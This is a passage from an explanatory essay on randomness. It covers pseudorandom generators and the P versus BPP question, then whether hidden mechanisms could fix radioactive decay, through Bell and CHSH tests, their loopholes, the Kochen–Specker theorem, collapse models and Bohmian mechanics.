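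The reputable generator made each number by comparing the numbers 103 and 250 places back, bit by bit, and writing a 1 wherever they differed. If both of those numbers were at least one half, their first bits were both 1, so the new number began with 0 and was below one half. The neighbour then always joined the cluster. Tests on pairs of numbers cannot detect this link between three numbers, but the cluster method was sensitive to it. According to Bertrand and colleagues, Ferrenberg's article argued that researchers need to check a generator with the algorithm that will use it, even if the generator has passed other tests.

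A cryptographic generator should be safe for any feasible simulation. If a simulation gave noticeably different answers with the generator's output than with true coin tosses, it could be used to tell the two apart, and by Yao's theorem the generator would not be secure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes the same argument about quicksort, a sorting method that uses random choices. If cryptographic generators exist, quicksort must run almost as fast with their output as with truly random numbers.

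### Can efficient algorithms do without randomness?

Some problems seem to need random choices for a fast solution. One is checking whether two long formulas, built from additions and multiplications, are always equal. Expanding them may take longer than the age of the universe, but inserting random numbers and comparing the results is quick. If the formulas differ and have degree d, values drawn at random from a set of 100d numbers will make them agree at most one time in a hundred. Several trials make an error extremely unlikely. Nobody knows an efficient method for this problem that uses no randomness.

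Computer scientists state the general question in terms of two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a deterministic program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. BPP contains those that a program with access to fair coin tosses can solve within the same kind of time limit, with at most a 1/3 chance of error on every input. Every problem in P is also in BPP, but whether the two classes are equal is an open question.

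In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that P and BPP, the classes of yes-or-no problems that can be solved efficiently without and with random bits, are equal if a plausible assumption holds. The assumption is that at least one problem solvable in exponential time requires networks of logic gates whose size also grows exponentially with the length of the input. Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed how to turn such a hard problem into a pseudorandom generator with a very short seed. If an efficient algorithm behaved differently on the generator's output than on true coin tosses, it could be used to build a small network for the hard problem, which would contradict the assumption.

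Because the seed is short, a program can remove chance altogether by running the algorithm once for every seed and taking the majority answer. For an input of 1,000 bits, the seed might have 30 bits, which allows about a billion seeds. Trying them all is slow, but the number of runs is only the cube of the input's length, so the total time still counts as efficient.

Most theorists expect that P equals BPP, but nobody has proved it. One success came in 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found an efficient deterministic method for deciding whether a number is prime, a problem that had long depended on coin tosses. Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo showed soon afterwards that an efficient deterministic method for comparing formulas would prove that certain problems need large networks. Mathematicians have sought proofs of this kind for decades without success.

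Even a proof that P equals BPP would not let a deterministic program make secret keys from public information, because other people could compute the same keys. In 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, students at Berkeley, found that the Netscape web browser made its encryption keys from the time of day and two identification numbers of the running program, so an attacker could guess a key quickly. Modern operating systems seed their cryptographic generators with physical noise, such as small variations in the timing of hardware, and some devices use quantum measurements.

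## Could a hidden mechanism decide when an atom decays?

A pseudorandom generator follows a simple rule, but its output looks random. Radioactive atoms might be similar, with something inside each one that fixes when it decays. Physicists proposed mechanisms of this kind in the early twentieth century, long before anyone knew how to test for them. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that a large class of hidden mechanisms conflicts with quantum theory. Experiments have since agreed with quantum theory, although it is less clear how much they reveal about radioactive decay.

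### Disorder and clocks inside the atom

Ernest Rutherford, who worked out the law of radioactive decay with Frederick Soddy in 1902 and 1903, expected a causal explanation to follow. He leaned towards J. J. Thomson's idea that particles circle or vibrate inside the atom, lose energy by radiating, and finally fly out. If so, all atoms of one kind that formed together should also break up together. But real atoms "have a life embracing all values from zero to infinity", a problem Rutherford recognised, as Kragh (2012) recounts in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*.

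A workable mechanism had to give identical atoms different lifetimes. In the early 1910s André Debierne, a chemist in Marie Curie's circle in Paris, suggested that the particles inside an atom move as chaotically as the molecules of a gas. The atom breaks up when they happen to fall into a rare, unstable arrangement. Suppose that the arrangement changes completely every τ seconds and that a fraction q of all arrangements are unstable. The probability of surviving for a time t is then

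(1 − q)^(t/τ) ≈ e^(−qt/τ)

This is the exponential law with a decay constant of q/τ, and the motion behind it can be entirely deterministic. An old atom is no more likely to decay in the next moment than a new one, because the disordered motion quickly erases any trace of its age.

The British physicist Frederick Lindemann published a more quantitative model in 1915, which became the most influential of its kind, according to *Models for radioactive disintegration*. It treats the particles in the nucleus as N independent clocks, each of which passes through a critical position ν times a second. The nucleus becomes unstable when all N particles pass through that position within a short time τ. One particle does so with probability ντ, and all N do so with probability (ντ)^N, so the decay constant is proportional to ν^N. Lindemann also assumed that the alpha particle comes out with energy hν,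 where h is Planck's constant, which makes the decay constant proportional to the Nth power of that energy. Hans Geiger and John Nuttall had found a relation in 1911 between the lifetimes of nuclei and the range of their alpha particles, which Lindemann used to calculate that N is about 80.

With an exponent of 80, a small difference in energy produces a very large difference in half-life. The alpha particle from polonium-214 has about 1.83 times the energy of one from uranium-238, and 1.83⁸⁰ is about 10²¹, close to the measured ratio of their half-lives. But Lindemann had taken the exponent from similar data, so the agreement was not evidence that the clocks existed. The model also required nearly all the positive particles in a nucleus to reach the critical position at the same time.

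No experiment refuted these models, but they attracted little attention, nothing else supported them, and the theory of tunnelling made them unnecessary in 1928. In *Quantum Mechanics and Radioactive Disintegration*, Gurney and Condon (1929) wrote that physicists had until then had to assume "the extraordinary conjunction of scores of independent events" inside the nucleus. Tunnelling requires no such coincidence, and Gurney and Condon accepted that probability governs particles everywhere.

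According to *Why are probabilistic laws governing quantum mechanics and neurobiology?*, a uranium-235 atom that used a literal clock to decay at a set time would have to count and store the passing time, often for hundreds of millions of years. The article concludes that the clock would be either much more complicated than the atom or itself random. Disorder of Debierne's kind avoids this difficulty because it needs no memory. In *Questionable Questions in Analysis and Synthesis*, Lacetera (2004) gives the example of a hollow plastic ball with holes in it and a small pellet inside. Someone who shakes the ball can't predict when the pellet will fly out, though the pellet obeys Newton's laws throughout.

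### Lifetimes fixed in advance

The simplest hidden variable for a nucleus is its own lifetime. Suppose that each nucleus, when it forms, receives a number u from an even spread between 0 and 1, and that it decays at the age

T = −(1/λ) ln u

where λ is the decay constant. T is greater than t exactly when u is less than e^(−λt), which has a probability of e^(−λt). The nuclei therefore follow the exponential law, although nothing happens by chance after they form. A sodium-22 nucleus with u = 0.9 lasts about five months, and one with u = 0.25 lasts 5.2 years.

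Nuclei can show no sign of ageing even if their lifetimes are fixed in advance. Among those that have lasted twenty years, the remaining lifetimes have the same spread as those of new nuclei, because the nuclei with shorter lifetimes have already decayed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *What Can Actually Be Proved About the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Paradox?*, use preset lifetimes to show that the lack of ageing does not rule out decay times fixed beforehand. If the preset lifetimes are independent of one another, a counter's clicks are as close to a Poisson process as they would be with real chance, so even careful counting cannot distinguish preset lifetimes from chance.

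The same method works for other measurements on a single particle. If an electron's spin is up along one direction, a measurement along a direction tilted by an angle θ gives "up" with probability cos²(θ/2). A hidden number u reproduces this if the result is "up" whenever u is less than cos²(θ/2). Later digits of u can determine the results of later measurements in the same way. To learn more, physicists had to compare measurements on two particles in different places.

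### Entangled pairs

Light has a polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. A polariser filters light by this direction, and a single photon that meets one either passes or does not. For two photons that meet polarisers at the same angle, the quantum state gives an amplitude for each of the four joint results. In one common state, the amplitudes for "both pass" and "neither passes" are each 1/√2, and those for the two mixed results are 0.

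No pair of separate states gives these amplitudes. If the first photon had amplitudes a for passing and b for not passing, and the second had c and d, the joint amplitudes would be the products ac, ad, bc and bd. Since ad is 0, either a or d must be 0, and then ac or bd is 0 too, but both should be 1/√2. A joint state that cannot be split in this way is entangled.

In this state the two photons give the same result whenever the polarisers are set to the same angle, whatever that angle is. Each photon passes half the time. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen discussed a similar case, in which measuring one particle lets a physicist predict the result for the other with certainty, without touching it. They argued that the second result must therefore have existed already, and that quantum theory is incomplete because its state does not contain it.

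For some measurements, a hidden mechanism can match the predictions of quantum theory exactly. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a source that tosses two coins for each pair of particles and gives both particles a copy of the results. For photons, the first coin could fix whether they pass a polarizer at 0 degrees and the second whether they pass one at 45 degrees. The two photons then always agree when they meet the same angle and agree half the time when they meet different ones, as quantum theory predicts. Bell found that shared instructions of this kind conflict with quantum theory at the angles in between.

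### Deriving the CHSH inequality

John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published the most widely used version of Bell's result in 1969. The two experimenters are conventionally called Alice and Bob. For every pair of photons, Alice and Bob each choose one of two polariser settings, 0 or 1, and record +1 if their photon passes and −1 if it doesn't.

Let w stand for all the hidden variables of a pair, and assume first that w fixes the answer to every measurement that Alice or Bob could make. Assume also locality, so that Alice's answer does not depend on Bob's setting, or Bob's on hers. Each pair then has four numbers, A₀ and A₁ for Alice's two settings and B₀ and B₁ for Bob's, and each number is +1 or −1. Consider the combination

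C = A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁)

If B₀ and B₁ are equal, the first bracket is 2 or −2 and the second is 0. If they are opposite, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Either way, C is 2 or −2.

Nobody can measure C for a single pair, because each photon meets only one setting. Alice and Bob can measure only averages. Let E₀₁ be the average product of their results over the pairs for which Alice chose 0 and Bob chose 1, and define the other three averages similarly. If p(w) is the probability distribution of the hidden variables, then

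E_xy = ∫ p(w) A_x(w) B_y(w) dw

for Alice's setting x and Bob's setting y. Here the argument needs measurement independence. If the choice of settings is uncorrelated with w, then p(w) is the same in all four averages, and the pairs that Alice and Bob measure with any two settings are a fair sample of all the pairs. The quantity

S = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁

is therefore the average of C. An average of numbers that are all 2 or −2 must lie between −2 and 2, which is the CHSH inequality.

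The inequality holds even if the answers are not fixed. Suppose w and the local setting give only a probability for each result. A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁ are then averages between −1 and 1. Since |B₀ + B₁| + |B₀ − B₁| is never more than 2, C still lies between −2 and 2 for every w. A value of S above 2 therefore conflicts with local chance as well as local determinism, so it does not by itself prove that anything happens by chance.

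### The quantum prediction

For the entangled photons, if Alice's photon passes a polariser at angle a, the Born rule gives Bob's photon a probability of cos²(a − b) of passing at angle b. The two results are equal with this probability and opposite with probability sin²(a − b), so the average product is

E = cos²(a − b) − sin²(a − b) = cos 2(a − b)

Let Alice choose between 0 and 45 degrees, and Bob between 22.5 and −22.5 degrees. In three of the four combinations the polarisers are 22.5 degrees apart, and E is cos 45°, or 0.707. When Alice chooses 45 and Bob −22.5, they are 67.5 degrees apart, and E is cos 135°, or −0.707. S subtracts this last value, so

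S = 4 × 0.707 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum state can give more.

Alice can't use these correlations to send Bob a message. His photons pass half the time whichever angle she chooses, and the pattern appears only when they compare their records. But the ban on faster-than-light messages doesn't explain the limit of 2.83, because Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich described an imaginary device that would reach S = 4 without allowing such messages either.

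If experiments give values above 2, then locality or measurement independence must fail. Deterministic theories remain possible, including Bohmian mechanics, which gives up locality, and superdeterminism, which gives up measurement independence.

### Tests without the known loopholes

Experiments from 1972 onwards agreed with quantum theory, but they left loopholes that could allow local hidden variables to explain the results. One is the locality loophole, in which the stations are so close together or so slow that a signal could carry Alice's setting to Bob's detector in time to affect his result.

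The detection loophole arises when detectors miss many particles. Suppose a source prepares each pair for one of the four combinations of settings, picked at random, and a particle registers only if it meets the setting it was prepared for. The source can fix the outcomes so that, whenever both particles register, the two results are equal for three of the combinations and opposite for the fourth. If Alice and Bob ignored pairs with an undetected particle, they would find S = 4, even though no influence passed between them and each detector missed only half its particles.

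In 2015 three groups closed both loopholes at once. At Delft in the Netherlands, Bas Hensen, Ronald Hanson and colleagues used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons met at a station in between. A certain pattern of detections there meant that the electrons were now entangled and that the trial counted. The electrons stayed in their diamonds and always gave a result, so no counted trial was lost to a missed detection. Reading out an electron took 3.7 microseconds, less than the 4.3 microseconds light needs to travel between the diamonds. The experiment was slow, producing only 245 counted trials in 220 hours.

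Groups in Vienna and at NIST in Boulder, Colorado, used photons and very efficient detectors, and counted missed photons as results. They used weakly entangled pairs because these tolerate more losses. S was therefore only slightly above 2, but they could run millions of trials. Under local hidden variables, the probability of an excess as large as the one in Vienna was below 10⁻³⁰. A group in Munich closed both loopholes with trapped rubidium atoms in 2017.

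In 2023 Andreas Wallraff's group at ETH Zurich did the same with superconducting circuits that behave like atoms with two energy levels. A microwave photon travels through a cold 30-metre pipe and entangles the circuits. Light takes 100 nanoseconds to cover this distance, so the group had to choose the settings and finish both measurements within that time. Storz, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Complete Self-Testing of a System of Remote Superconducting Qubits*, describe a second run on the same equipment, with 16.8 million trials in about 40 minutes and less signal loss in the pipe.

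| Experiment | Entangled systems | Distance | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | electrons in diamond | 1.3 km | 2.42 |
| Vienna, 2015 | photons | 58 m | just above 2 |
| Boulder, 2015 | photons | 185 m | just above 2 |
| Munich, 2017 | rubidium atoms | 398 m | 2.22 |
| Zurich, 2023 | superconducting circuits | 30 m | 2.07 |
| Zurich, 2024 | superconducting circuits | 30 m | 2.24 |

Delft's value has a standard error of 0.20, so luck alone could produce a value that high about 4 per cent of the time. The Zurich value of 2.07 is lower but much stronger evidence, because it lies more than twenty standard errors above 2.

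The devices might also change their behaviour according to earlier results, which is the memory loophole. Storz and colleagues addressed this by using statistics that do not assume the trials are independent or alike. To support measurement independence, the loophole-free tests choose settings with fast random number generators at each station, and other tests have taken theirs from starlight. These precautions make a correlation between the settings and the hidden variables less plausible, but nothing can rule one out completely.

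### When the source drifts

*A Preparation Nonstationarity Loophole in Superconducting-Qubit Bell Tests* (Pal, Karoliya and colleagues, January 2026) describes another way for S to exceed 2. The control electronics of a quantum processor drift slowly, so the pairs it prepares at the start of an experiment may differ from those at the end. If the processor runs the four combinations of settings one after another, each average comes from a slightly different kind of pair.

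Let δ be the largest difference between the distributions of hidden variables behind any two of the averages, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Take one average as the reference. Drift can move each of the other three by at most 2δ, so local hidden variables can reach

S = 2 + 6δ

Imitating the full quantum value of 2.83 requires a δ of at least 0.138. On two IBM processors, the researchers found drift too large to be due to chance, and it remained after they corrected for errors in reading out the results. Their measurements show that δ is greater than zero but not how much the four averages differ, so this does not establish that drift explains the observed values of S.

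Pal and colleagues distinguish this loophole from a failure of measurement independence, because the experimenter's choices can still be free. It affects the derivation at the same step, since p(w) is no longer the same in all four averages. The loophole-free tests largely avoid it by choosing new random settings for every trial, which spreads any drift evenly over the four combinations of settings. On a single processor, the circuits are also too near each other to close the locality loophole. The finding is a good reason to distrust quick Bell tests on quantum computers, but it barely weakens the results from Delft or Zurich.

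### Does Bell's theorem cover radioactive decay?

In *Random Radioactive Decay*, a reply on the University of Illinois physics website, Mike W. (2018) applies Bell's result to nuclei and states that no hidden variables determine when they decay, unless the whole universe is conspiring to trick us. That exception covers failures of measurement independence but not nonlocal hidden variables.

The argument against local hidden mechanisms also has a gap, because Bell's theorem requires a choice of measurement settings and a nucleus on a shelf involves no such choice. If only one measurement is possible, a source can always draw all the results in advance, with the right probabilities, and give each particle its own. Preset lifetimes are results drawn in this way.

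The usual argument for extending the results of Bell tests to nuclear decay relies on the universality of quantum theory, which gives both the half-life of uranium and the correlations between photons in a Bell test. Bell tests show that no local hidden variables can underlie the theory's predictions for photons, electrons, atoms and circuits, provided that measurement independence holds. It is logically possible that a local mechanism specific to nuclei reproduces the quantum probabilities, but nobody has found any sign of one. Einstein noted in 1916 that an excited atom spontaneously emits light according to the same law as radioactive decay, and the experiments in Delft and Munich used this kind of emission to create their entangled pairs.

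A Bell test can involve the time of emission. In 1989 James Franson proposed emitting two photons together and sending each through its own device with a short and a long path. If both photons take the short path or both take the long one, they arrive together, and there is no way to tell which happened. Quantum theory then predicts correlations that depend on settings in the two devices, with S up to 2.83. But experimenters have to discard the half of the pairs whose photons take different paths, and Sven Aerts and colleagues showed in 1999 that photons with preset emission times could therefore produce the same data. Later versions avoid this problem with a different layout of paths.

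Physicists have also studied entangled particles that are unstable. B mesons, which last about 1.5 trillionths of a second, turn into their antiparticles and back again as they travel. When a pair is entangled, the probability that both decay as the same type depends on the difference between their decay times, much as the results for photons depend on the angle between the polarisers. In 2007 the Belle experiment in Japan found that such pairs behaved as quantum theory predicts, and it ruled out two local models.

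Nobody chooses when a B meson decays, however, so a source could give every pair a preset list of two decay times and two types, and the data would look the same. This objection also applies to the entangled pairs of top quarks that the ATLAS experiment near Geneva reported in 2023, because the directions of a quark's decay products reveal its spin and nobody sets those directions. An experimenter can intervene with kaons, another kind of meson, by putting a slab of material in their path, which forces a kaon to react as particle or antiparticle at that point. But kaons decay so quickly compared with the time they take to change type that S stays below 2 in the simplest test of this sort. These experiments are good evidence that unstable particles obey quantum theory, but the argument from universality remains a much stronger reason to think that no local mechanism fixes the decay.

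### The Kochen–Specker theorem

In 1967 the mathematicians Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved a result about the idea that every measurable quantity has a fixed value that measurements only reveal. Their result involves no distant stations. A short proof by Asher Peres and David Mermin uses nine quantities of two particles with spin. Here x₁ is the first particle's spin along the x axis, written as +1 or −1, and x₁y₂ is the product of the first particle's x spin and the second's y spin, measured as a single quantity.

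| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
| Middle | y₂ | y₁ | y₁y₂ |
| Bottom | x₁y₂ | y₁x₂ | z₁z₂ |

The three quantities in any row or column can be measured together. In quantum theory, their product is always +1 for each row and for the left and centre columns, and always −1 for the right column. If the nine quantities had fixed values of +1 or −1 that gave these products, multiplying all nine row by row would give +1, but multiplying them column by column would give −1. The order of multiplication cannot change the result, so no such set of values exists.

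This holds for every state of the two particles, entangled or not. The argument assumes noncontextuality, which means that a quantity's value does not depend on what else someone measures with it. The value of x₁x₂, for example, must be the same whether an experimenter measures the top row or the right column. Bell's theorem needs a similar assumption, but there the distance between the stations justifies it. A single system has no such justification, so a hidden variable theory can avoid the argument's conclusion by letting the result depend on the whole arrangement of the equipment, as Bohmian mechanics does.

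The original theorem shows that some quantity lacks a fixed value but does not identify which one. *Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing* (Agüero Trejo, Calude and Stoica, 2026) relies on a later version that does. It applies when a system with at least three possible results is prepared in a known state and a yes-or-no measurement tests whether it is in some other particular state. If quantum theory gives "yes" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the answer does not exist before the measurement. The proof assumes noncontextuality. It also assumes that the answer for the prepared state is definitely "yes" and that, as in quantum theory, exactly one "yes" occurs in each complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities.

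This version can be applied to radioactive decay, because nobody has to choose when the decay happens. By the Schrödinger equation, checking whether a nucleus is still in its original state an hour from now is equivalent to making a certain yes-or-no measurement on it now, and the probability of "yes" is the probability that it survives the hour. On the theorem's assumptions, the answer is not yet fixed, so any preset lifetime would have to be contextual. Agüero Trejo and colleagues call the absence of a prior value genuine randomness. That goes further than the theorem does, because the theorem's proof involves other measurements that nobody could carry out on a nucleus, and a defender of hidden lifetimes would reject the assumption of noncontextuality.

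### A quantum jump that gives warning

Even without a hidden mechanism, a decay might show some sign that it was about to happen. In 2019 Zlatko Minev, Michel Devoret and colleagues at Yale published an experiment on this question, *To Catch and Reverse a Quantum Jump Mid-Flight*. They used a superconducting circuit with a ground level and two higher levels, called bright and dark. A strong signal drove the circuit between the ground and bright levels, and their detector clicked about once a microsecond. A much weaker signal occasionally moved the circuit to the dark level, and the clicks stopped.

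A pause in the clicks gave advance warning of a jump. As the pause continued, the circuit's state moved smoothly from ground to dark over several microseconds, along the same path each time. After about four microseconds without clicks, the jump was roughly half complete. The researchers programmed fast electronics to send a pulse at that moment, which returned the circuit to the ground level about four times in five.

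The experimenters could not predict when a jump would begin. Jumps happened about every 30 microseconds on average, and nothing in the earlier clicks showed which click would be the last before a long silence. Many silences ended after a microsecond or two with another click, which put the circuit back in the ground level. The quantum theory that predicted the smooth path treats the times of the clicks as random.

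There is no equivalent warning before a nucleus decays. In the circuit, the ground level produces clicks and the dark level does not, so every moment without a click makes the dark level more likely. A uranium nucleus emits no signal before it decays, and an hour without a decay leaves its quantum state practically unchanged.

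## Which accounts of quantum theory are deterministic, and would any allow prediction?

Physicists agree on how to calculate the probability of a quantum result, but they disagree about what happens when one result occurs. Some accounts involve real chance. Others are deterministic, and in two of these, Bohmian mechanics and superdeterminism, the result is already fixed before the measurement, but nobody has found a way to predict it.

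The disagreement starts with the Schrödinger equation, which is linear. If two starting states each lead to a certain end state, a combination of the starting states leads to the same combination of the end states. Suppose a detector shows "up" for a spin-up electron and "down" for a spin-down one. If an electron has amplitudes of 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, the equation gives a joint state with the same amplitudes for the detector showing "up" and "down". Nobody has seen a detector show both. Either the equation sometimes fails, the quantum state leaves something out, or both results happen.

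The parts of such a combination, called branches, quickly leave different traces in the surrounding air and light and then stop noticeably affecting one another. Physicists call this process decoherence. Krawciw and Crutchfield (2026), in *Analog Explorations of Quantum State Measurement*, note that it explains which physical processes act as measurements. But decoherence does not select the branch that an observer finds.

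### Collapse during a measurement

Textbook quantum theory, which John von Neumann systematized in 1932, treats the quantum state as a complete description and its collapse, the random jump to one result, as a real event. On this account, the world is not deterministic. Allori and Bricmont (2025) note in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* that even Laplace's intelligence could not predict a result, because no information about it exists before the collapse.

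The main difficulty is that measurement has no exact definition. Atoms obey the Schrödinger equation, and a detector consists of atoms, so it is unclear why a detector should make the state jump. It is also unclear what happened before anyone made measurements.

Defenders reply that physicists can place the jump at different points without changing any prediction they can check in practice. When an alpha particle sets off a counter, the probability that a physicist hears a click is the same whether the state collapses in the counter or in the physicist's ear. On this view, quantum theory only has to predict observations. John Bell complained that this restricts physics to "piddling laboratory operations".

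### Collapse without a measurement

In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a single law for all physical systems. It governs the wave function, the part of the quantum state that gives an amplitude for each possible position. A particle's wave function follows the Schrödinger equation except at random moments, when it suddenly shrinks to a region about 10⁻⁷ metres wide. This happens to each particle at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second, or once every 300 million years or so on average.

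The pointer of a measuring device has around 10²³ particles. If its state combines two positions, the particles are entangled, so the collapse of any one of them fixes the position of them all. With so many particles, the first collapse happens in about a ten-millionth of a second. The time and place of each collapse are random, and the probabilities of the places follow the Born rule. On this account, the world is not deterministic, and nobody could predict the result of an individual measurement.

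The theory adds two new constants, the rate and the width, that the rest of physics does not explain. Supporters answer that experiments can measure them, because the theory's predictions differ slightly from those of ordinary quantum theory. In a later version, continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL), a weak random noise that acts all the time replaces the sudden collapses. The noise shakes every particle, which makes charged particles emit X-rays.

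Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for these X-rays in a detector with 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon, under a mountain at Gran Sasso in Italy. Four months of data showed no significant excess over the known background. The strength of the radiation depends on the ratio of the collapse rate to the square of the width. The values proposed in 1986 give a ratio of 0.01 per second per square metre, but the data set an upper limit of 0.0037. This was the first experiment to exclude these values for CSL.

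This limit assumes noise of equal strength at all frequencies. Only the highest frequencies produce X-rays, so X-ray searches would miss noise that lacks those frequencies. Mechanical experiments can search for such noise at lower frequencies. *Improved bounds on collapse models from rotational noise of LISA Pathfinder* (2025) derives limits from two masses that fell freely inside a satellite. The physicist Stephen Adler had proposed collapse rates around 100 million times higher than the original one. *Taming a macroscopic free mass through continuous quantum measurement* (2026) excludes part of Adler's range at low frequencies. The noise also cannot be arbitrarily weak, because a barely visible speck could then stay in two places for longer than the hundredth of a second that the eye needs to notice it.

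Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose independently linked collapse to gravity. On their proposal, a combination of two positions lasts for about

τ = ħ/E

where E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If particles were points, E would be infinite, so the theory has to spread each particle's mass over some distance R₀. Diósi added a noise that produces the collapse, and this noise also makes charges radiate. Penrose's approach suggests taking R₀ from the natural spread of a nucleus in a crystal, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in cold germanium.

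An experiment at Gran Sasso in 2021 showed that R₀ must be more than ten times larger, and the xenon detector has since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Several members of the 2021 team, including Diósi, argue in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) that the experiment ruled out the combination of Diósi's noise with Penrose's value of R₀, but did not test the formula for τ, because Penrose gives no detailed law of motion and so predicts no radiation. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) presents a gravitational model without the noise, to which the limits do not apply.

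Detecting spontaneous collapse would show that the Schrödinger equation sometimes fails, but not that collapse is random. Krawciw and Crutchfield built an electrical circuit that imitates the measurement of a spin. Its voltages follow deterministic equations and settle on one of two results, depending on a hidden voltage that represents a hidden variable. In 300 runs, the frequencies matched the Born rule to within about 0.02. Someone who read the hidden voltage could have predicted nearly every result. Krawciw and Crutchfield chose the equations to give the Born rule, so the circuit is not evidence that nature works this way. Deterministic changes to the Schrödinger equation also tend to allow faster-than-light signals.

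### Bohmian mechanics

Louis de Broglie in the 1920s and David Bohm in 1952 proposed that particles always have exact positions. The wave function never collapses, and it guides the particles. A particle of mass m at position Q moves at the velocity

dQ/dt = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

where ψ is the wave function, ∇ψ is its rate of change in space, and Im takes the imaginary part. The right-hand side is calculated at the particle's own position. For a regular wave ψ = e^(ikx), the ratio ∇ψ/ψ is ik, so the particle moves at the steady speed ħk/m. With several particles, ψ depends on all their positions at once, so the velocity of one can depend on where the others are.

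Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, illustrate the theory with a Stern–Gerlach device, a magnet that deflects particles up or down according to their spin. If the spin is definite along a perpendicular axis, each result has a probability of 1/2. The magnet splits the wave into an upper and a lower packet. The particle's starting position determines the result, because a particle goes up if it starts in the top half of the original wave and down if it starts in the bottom half.

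If the experimenter turns the magnet upside down, a particle in the top half still goes up, but "up" now corresponds to the opposite spin. The result therefore depends on the equipment and does not reveal a spin that the particle already had. This dependence is why the Kochen–Specker theorem does not rule out the theory.

Radioactive decay works in the same way. Nogami, Toyama and van Dijk, in *Bohmian description of a decaying quantum system*, calculated the paths of a particle that escapes from a sphere of radius a through a thin barrier at its surface. The paths never cross, so particles that start nearest the barrier get out first. For a particle that starts at a distance r₀ from the centre, let s be the probability of starting closer to the centre than that. In their model,

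s = r₀/a − (1/2π) sin(2πr₀/a)

The particle escapes when the probability of still being inside has fallen to s. By the exponential law with decay constant λ, that happens at the time

T = −(1/λ) ln s

This is the formula for lifetimes fixed in advance, with s as the hidden number u. A particle that starts halfway out has s = 1/2 and escapes after about one half-life. A particle that starts a quarter of the way out has s ≈ 0.09 and escapes after about 3.5 half-lives. The calculated paths fit the formula well except for the earliest escapes, because decay starts more slowly than the exponential law predicts.

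### Why nobody can know the positions

Bohmian mechanics is deterministic, and someone who knew the wave function and every particle's position could predict each click of a Geiger counter. But people cannot learn the positions accurately enough. The theory assumes that the particles' initial positions followed the probabilities given by the Born rule, a condition called quantum equilibrium. The guiding equation preserves this condition, so the Born rule holds at all later times.

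Suppose a physicist first measures whether the particle in the Stern–Gerlach example is in the top half of its wave. If it is, the measurement leaves a narrower wave that covers only the top half. The magnet then splits this new wave, and the particle goes up only if it is in the top half of the new wave, which again has probability 1/2.

Allori and Bricmont compare locating a particle to measuring temperature. A thermometer can measure a body's temperature only if the two are not already in equilibrium with each other. Similarly, instruments in quantum equilibrium cannot locate a particle more precisely than its wave function allows. Only an external observer that needs no instruments, such as Laplace's intelligence, could know the exact positions of particles.

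The physicist Antony Valentini has argued since 1991 that quantum equilibrium is a condition that matter has reached, much as hot coffee cools to room temperature, rather than a law. In simulations that Valentini and Hans Westman published in 2005, particles that started with other distributions soon came close to the distribution given by the Born rule. But some matter from the early universe might never have reached equilibrium, and Valentini has suggested looking for its traces in the cosmic microwave background.

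Particles known to lie unusually close to the centre of their waves would make better measuring instruments than ordinary particles. One of them could interact with an electron so weakly that the electron's wave hardly changed, and the particle's movement would still reveal where the electron was. An ordinary particle's starting position would be too uncertain for such a small push to show. Knowing the electron's position, a physicist could predict the result of the next spin measurement.

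Particles outside equilibrium would also allow signals faster than light. When two distant particles are entangled, Alice's choice of measurement setting instantly changes how Bob's particle moves. These changes cancel out in Bob's statistics when the particles are in equilibrium, but otherwise they would not, and Bob could work out Alice's choice from the share of his particles that went up. Nobody has found particles outside equilibrium.

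The most common objection to Bohmian mechanics is that it conflicts with relativity. Its guiding equation requires a single "now" for the whole universe, but in relativity, observers moving differently disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Bohmians reply that Bell tests already force physicists to give up locality or some other basic assumption, and that no experiment in equilibrium could detect the special "now". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that Bohm's theory doesn't yet offer an alternative to the quantum field theories that describe particle physics. Bell proposed an extension to fields, but it involves chance.

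### A law against patterns

Quantum equilibrium is the assumption that the particles' starting positions were typical, but any single arrangement has a probability of zero, so it is hard to say which ones count as typical. The philosopher David Albert suggested imagining that God placed the particles by some chance procedure, which would explain the probabilities by a process outside the theory.

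Barrett and colleagues use algorithmic randomness instead. In their version, a law of nature requires the starting arrangement of the universe to be Martin-Löf random relative to the Born rule's probabilities rather than a fair coin's. They illustrate this with an endless row of particles and a random series of 1s and 0s. Each 1 puts a particle in the top half of its wave and each 0 puts one in the bottom half, so measuring the spins reproduces the series. Further digits fix each position ever more finely, so that measurements along other directions are random as well.

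Any computable programme of measurements on such a universe provably gives a random series of results. If a measurement is repeated endlessly on independent, identically prepared particles, the frequencies are certain to approach the Born rule, whereas in the usual theory they do so only with probability 1. The exception is that someone who knew the exact positions could turn each magnet so that every particle went up, but no computable rule could generate those directions.

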